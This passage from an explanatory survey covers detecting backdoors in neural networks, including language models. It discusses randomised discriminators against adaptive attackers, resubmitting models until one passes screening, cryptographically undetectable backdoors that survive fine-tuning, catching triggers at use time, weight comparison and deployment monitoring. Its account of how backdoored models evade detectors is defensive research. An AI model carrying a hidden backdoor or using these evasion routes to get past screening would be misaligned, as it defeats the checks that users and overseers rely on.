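| Colour photographs, blended | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Speech commands, localised | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Speech commands, blended | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity records, localised | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Electricity records, blended | Above 0.999 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, localised | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The average is 0.96 against an ordinary attacker and 0.89 against the adaptive one. Preparing a model for one draw evidently helps the attacker against another, but much less than knowing the draw actually used.

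Xu and colleagues write that trying to evade detection sometimes made a model easier to detect. The table doesn't support that for the randomised version, which did worse against the adaptive attacker in all nine cases. In two of those cases, localised triggers in photographs and in film reviews, it still scored higher than the ordinary version did with no evasion.

A discriminator with an AUC of 0.89 can still miss many backdoored models. If clean and backdoored models' scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 85% of backdoored models at an AUC of 0.97, 54% at 0.89, and only about a quarter at 0.76. The test covered just one kind of adaptive attacker, so detection rates could be lower against others.

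### What secrecy costs

The randomised version reuses the shadow models, which take nearly all the preparation time. For each new draw, the defender has to repeat only the final training step, which took about two minutes for the original version on digits. Xu and colleagues add that the defender can use one draw for a whole batch of candidates, as long as it stays secret.

Random weights can also make the discriminator worse. With no adaptive attacker, the AUC on photographs with blended triggers was 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary version. Each draw of weights produces scores on its own scale, so the defender has to rerun the clean calibration models before setting a threshold.

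Secrecy is hardest to keep when the candidate runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier receives every query. In that case, the defender should use each set of queries for only one inspection. Outsiders also have difficulty checking a secret test. To help them, the defender can publish a cryptographic hash of the queries and the discriminator's weights before the inspection, then release the files after retiring them. Anyone can then confirm that the defender didn't change the test after seeing the result.

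### Limits on repeated submissions

When a marketplace screens models for many suppliers, a supplier can also keep submitting new versions. If the marketplace returns a numerical score each time, the supplier gradually learns what the discriminator responds to, though it learns less if the marketplace returns only a pass or fail.

A fresh draw for each submission makes earlier answers less useful, but it also gives a rejected supplier another chance to pass by luck. If a backdoored model has a 10% chance of passing each test, as in the earlier example, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in twenty submissions. The marketplace should therefore limit submissions and count earlier failures against later versions. It also has to know who its suppliers are, or a rejected one can start again under another name.

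There is little direct evidence about how well submission limits work. TrojAI restricted how often research teams could submit, and found no sign that they had extracted information about the hidden test models. But those teams were submitting detectors, so the result is weak evidence of how well limits would work against suppliers trying to get a backdoored model accepted.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

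Keeping queries secret cannot help against the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, described earlier. Their proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. It covers every search whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That includes every practical set of queries, even if the defender chooses each query after seeing earlier answers.

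A defender who captures inputs containing the trigger still cannot use them to make new ones. The backdoor can also survive further training, so fine-tuning a suspect model does not reliably remove it.

Their result for defenders who can see the weights is much narrower. It covers two kinds of simple network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that for one of the two kinds, the hidden backdoor gives its owner no special power, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does.

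Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small, so even a defender who sees every weight and has unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart.

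If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance is roughly the square root of m/n. If it compresses a million numbers into 100, the distance is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the best possible detector is right about 50.5% of the time.

This backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, unlike a sticker that changes a label. This could cause a false match or hide a real difference. The theorem doesn't cover most image classifiers, because they also train their first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of the earlier work to language models as far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled programs. They also cite 2026 work on hiding backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, so the theory is moving closer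 to models that people use.

Kaneko's reply, described earlier, rules out this kind of cryptographic protection for attackers who can only mislabel training data.

### Catching the trigger in use

Testing the model alone can be hopeless, so *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task. The defender has the model's weights and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a trigger drawn at random after the original model is fixed. The paper shows that defence can be impossible without this restriction. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the paper's positive results describe a favourable case for the defender.

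The defence relies on the suspect model being right on nearly all inputs except those containing the trigger. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model, trains a new model on them, and compares the two models' answers on the input being checked. If the answers differ, the input is suspicious. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough to avoid the inputs that the attacker altered.

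The required sample size depends on the VC dimension, d, of the family of models, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. With about m examples, a suitable learning method is wrong on at most d/m of new inputs. If the attacker altered a share ε of all inputs, the chance that the sample contains an altered input is at most about mε.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker altered one input in a million. With 30,000 examples, both risks are about 3%, and the defender can reduce the overall error by repeating the process and taking a majority vote. If the attacker altered one input in 1,000, the same sample would contain about 30 altered inputs. No sample size would work, because the sample would have to be both much larger and much smaller than 1,000 examples.

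Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender's chance of failure is proportional to d × ε, up to a maximum of 50%, the failure rate of random guessing. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch in use but harder to find by querying the model beforehand.

The exact method takes far too long to run on large problems. Defenders with realistic computing power can efficiently defend any family of models that they can efficiently learn. But if programs can be scrambled so that nobody can work out how they operate, as many cryptographers believe, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so there is no general guarantee for them.

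Simpler models can be much easier to defend. For decision trees with random inputs, the defender only has to check whether an input reaches an unusually deep branch, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

### Evidence from outside the logits

**Weights** can expose a backdoor that doesn't show in a model's logits. In the language-model experiments described earlier, comparing a model's weights with the base model's still revealed most backdoors after training had removed their traces from the logits on clean prompts. An attacker who has prepared for a logit test may not have prepared for a weight comparison, but the defender needs the model's weights and usually a trusted base model to run one.

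Provenance (evidence of who made a model and how) helps even against backdoors that no test can find, because choosing a more trustworthy supplier reduces the risk from those too. Reese and colleagues recommend checking provenance but didn't measure how much this lowers the risk. They also warn that insiders can tamper with a model at an otherwise honest supplier.

A supplier could in principle also prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone. The buyer could supply these numbers, or several independent parties could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach suits only buyers who specify the training and need someone else's computers, because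 a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed adding random noise to each input before the model classifies it, which can weaken a backdoor even if the defender hasn't detected it. The noise can disrupt a trigger that makes only small changes to the input. However, the defender has to know roughly how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can allow for it. Enough noise to disrupt a large trigger may also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

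Monitoring after deployment has an advantage over testing because the attacker eventually has to send the trigger to the model. But the trigger is hard to recognise among ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of which contain a trigger, and the monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 1% would be real. Reese and colleagues suggest using a filter that takes little compute to set suspicious inputs aside for slower, more accurate analysis.

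After an incident, blocking the inputs that the attacker used may not be enough, because many others may satisfy the same rule. If the backdoor came only from mislabelled training data, Kaneko's result means that a defender with the weights can learn the rule from labelled examples, which could come from the incident or from deliberate attempts to provoke the behaviour. In one set of experiments, labels from a trigger-inversion method were also good enough for moderately complex rules, although the defender needed more of them. If digital signatures protect the backdoor, the captured inputs would not reveal the rule, and the safest response would be to replace the model.
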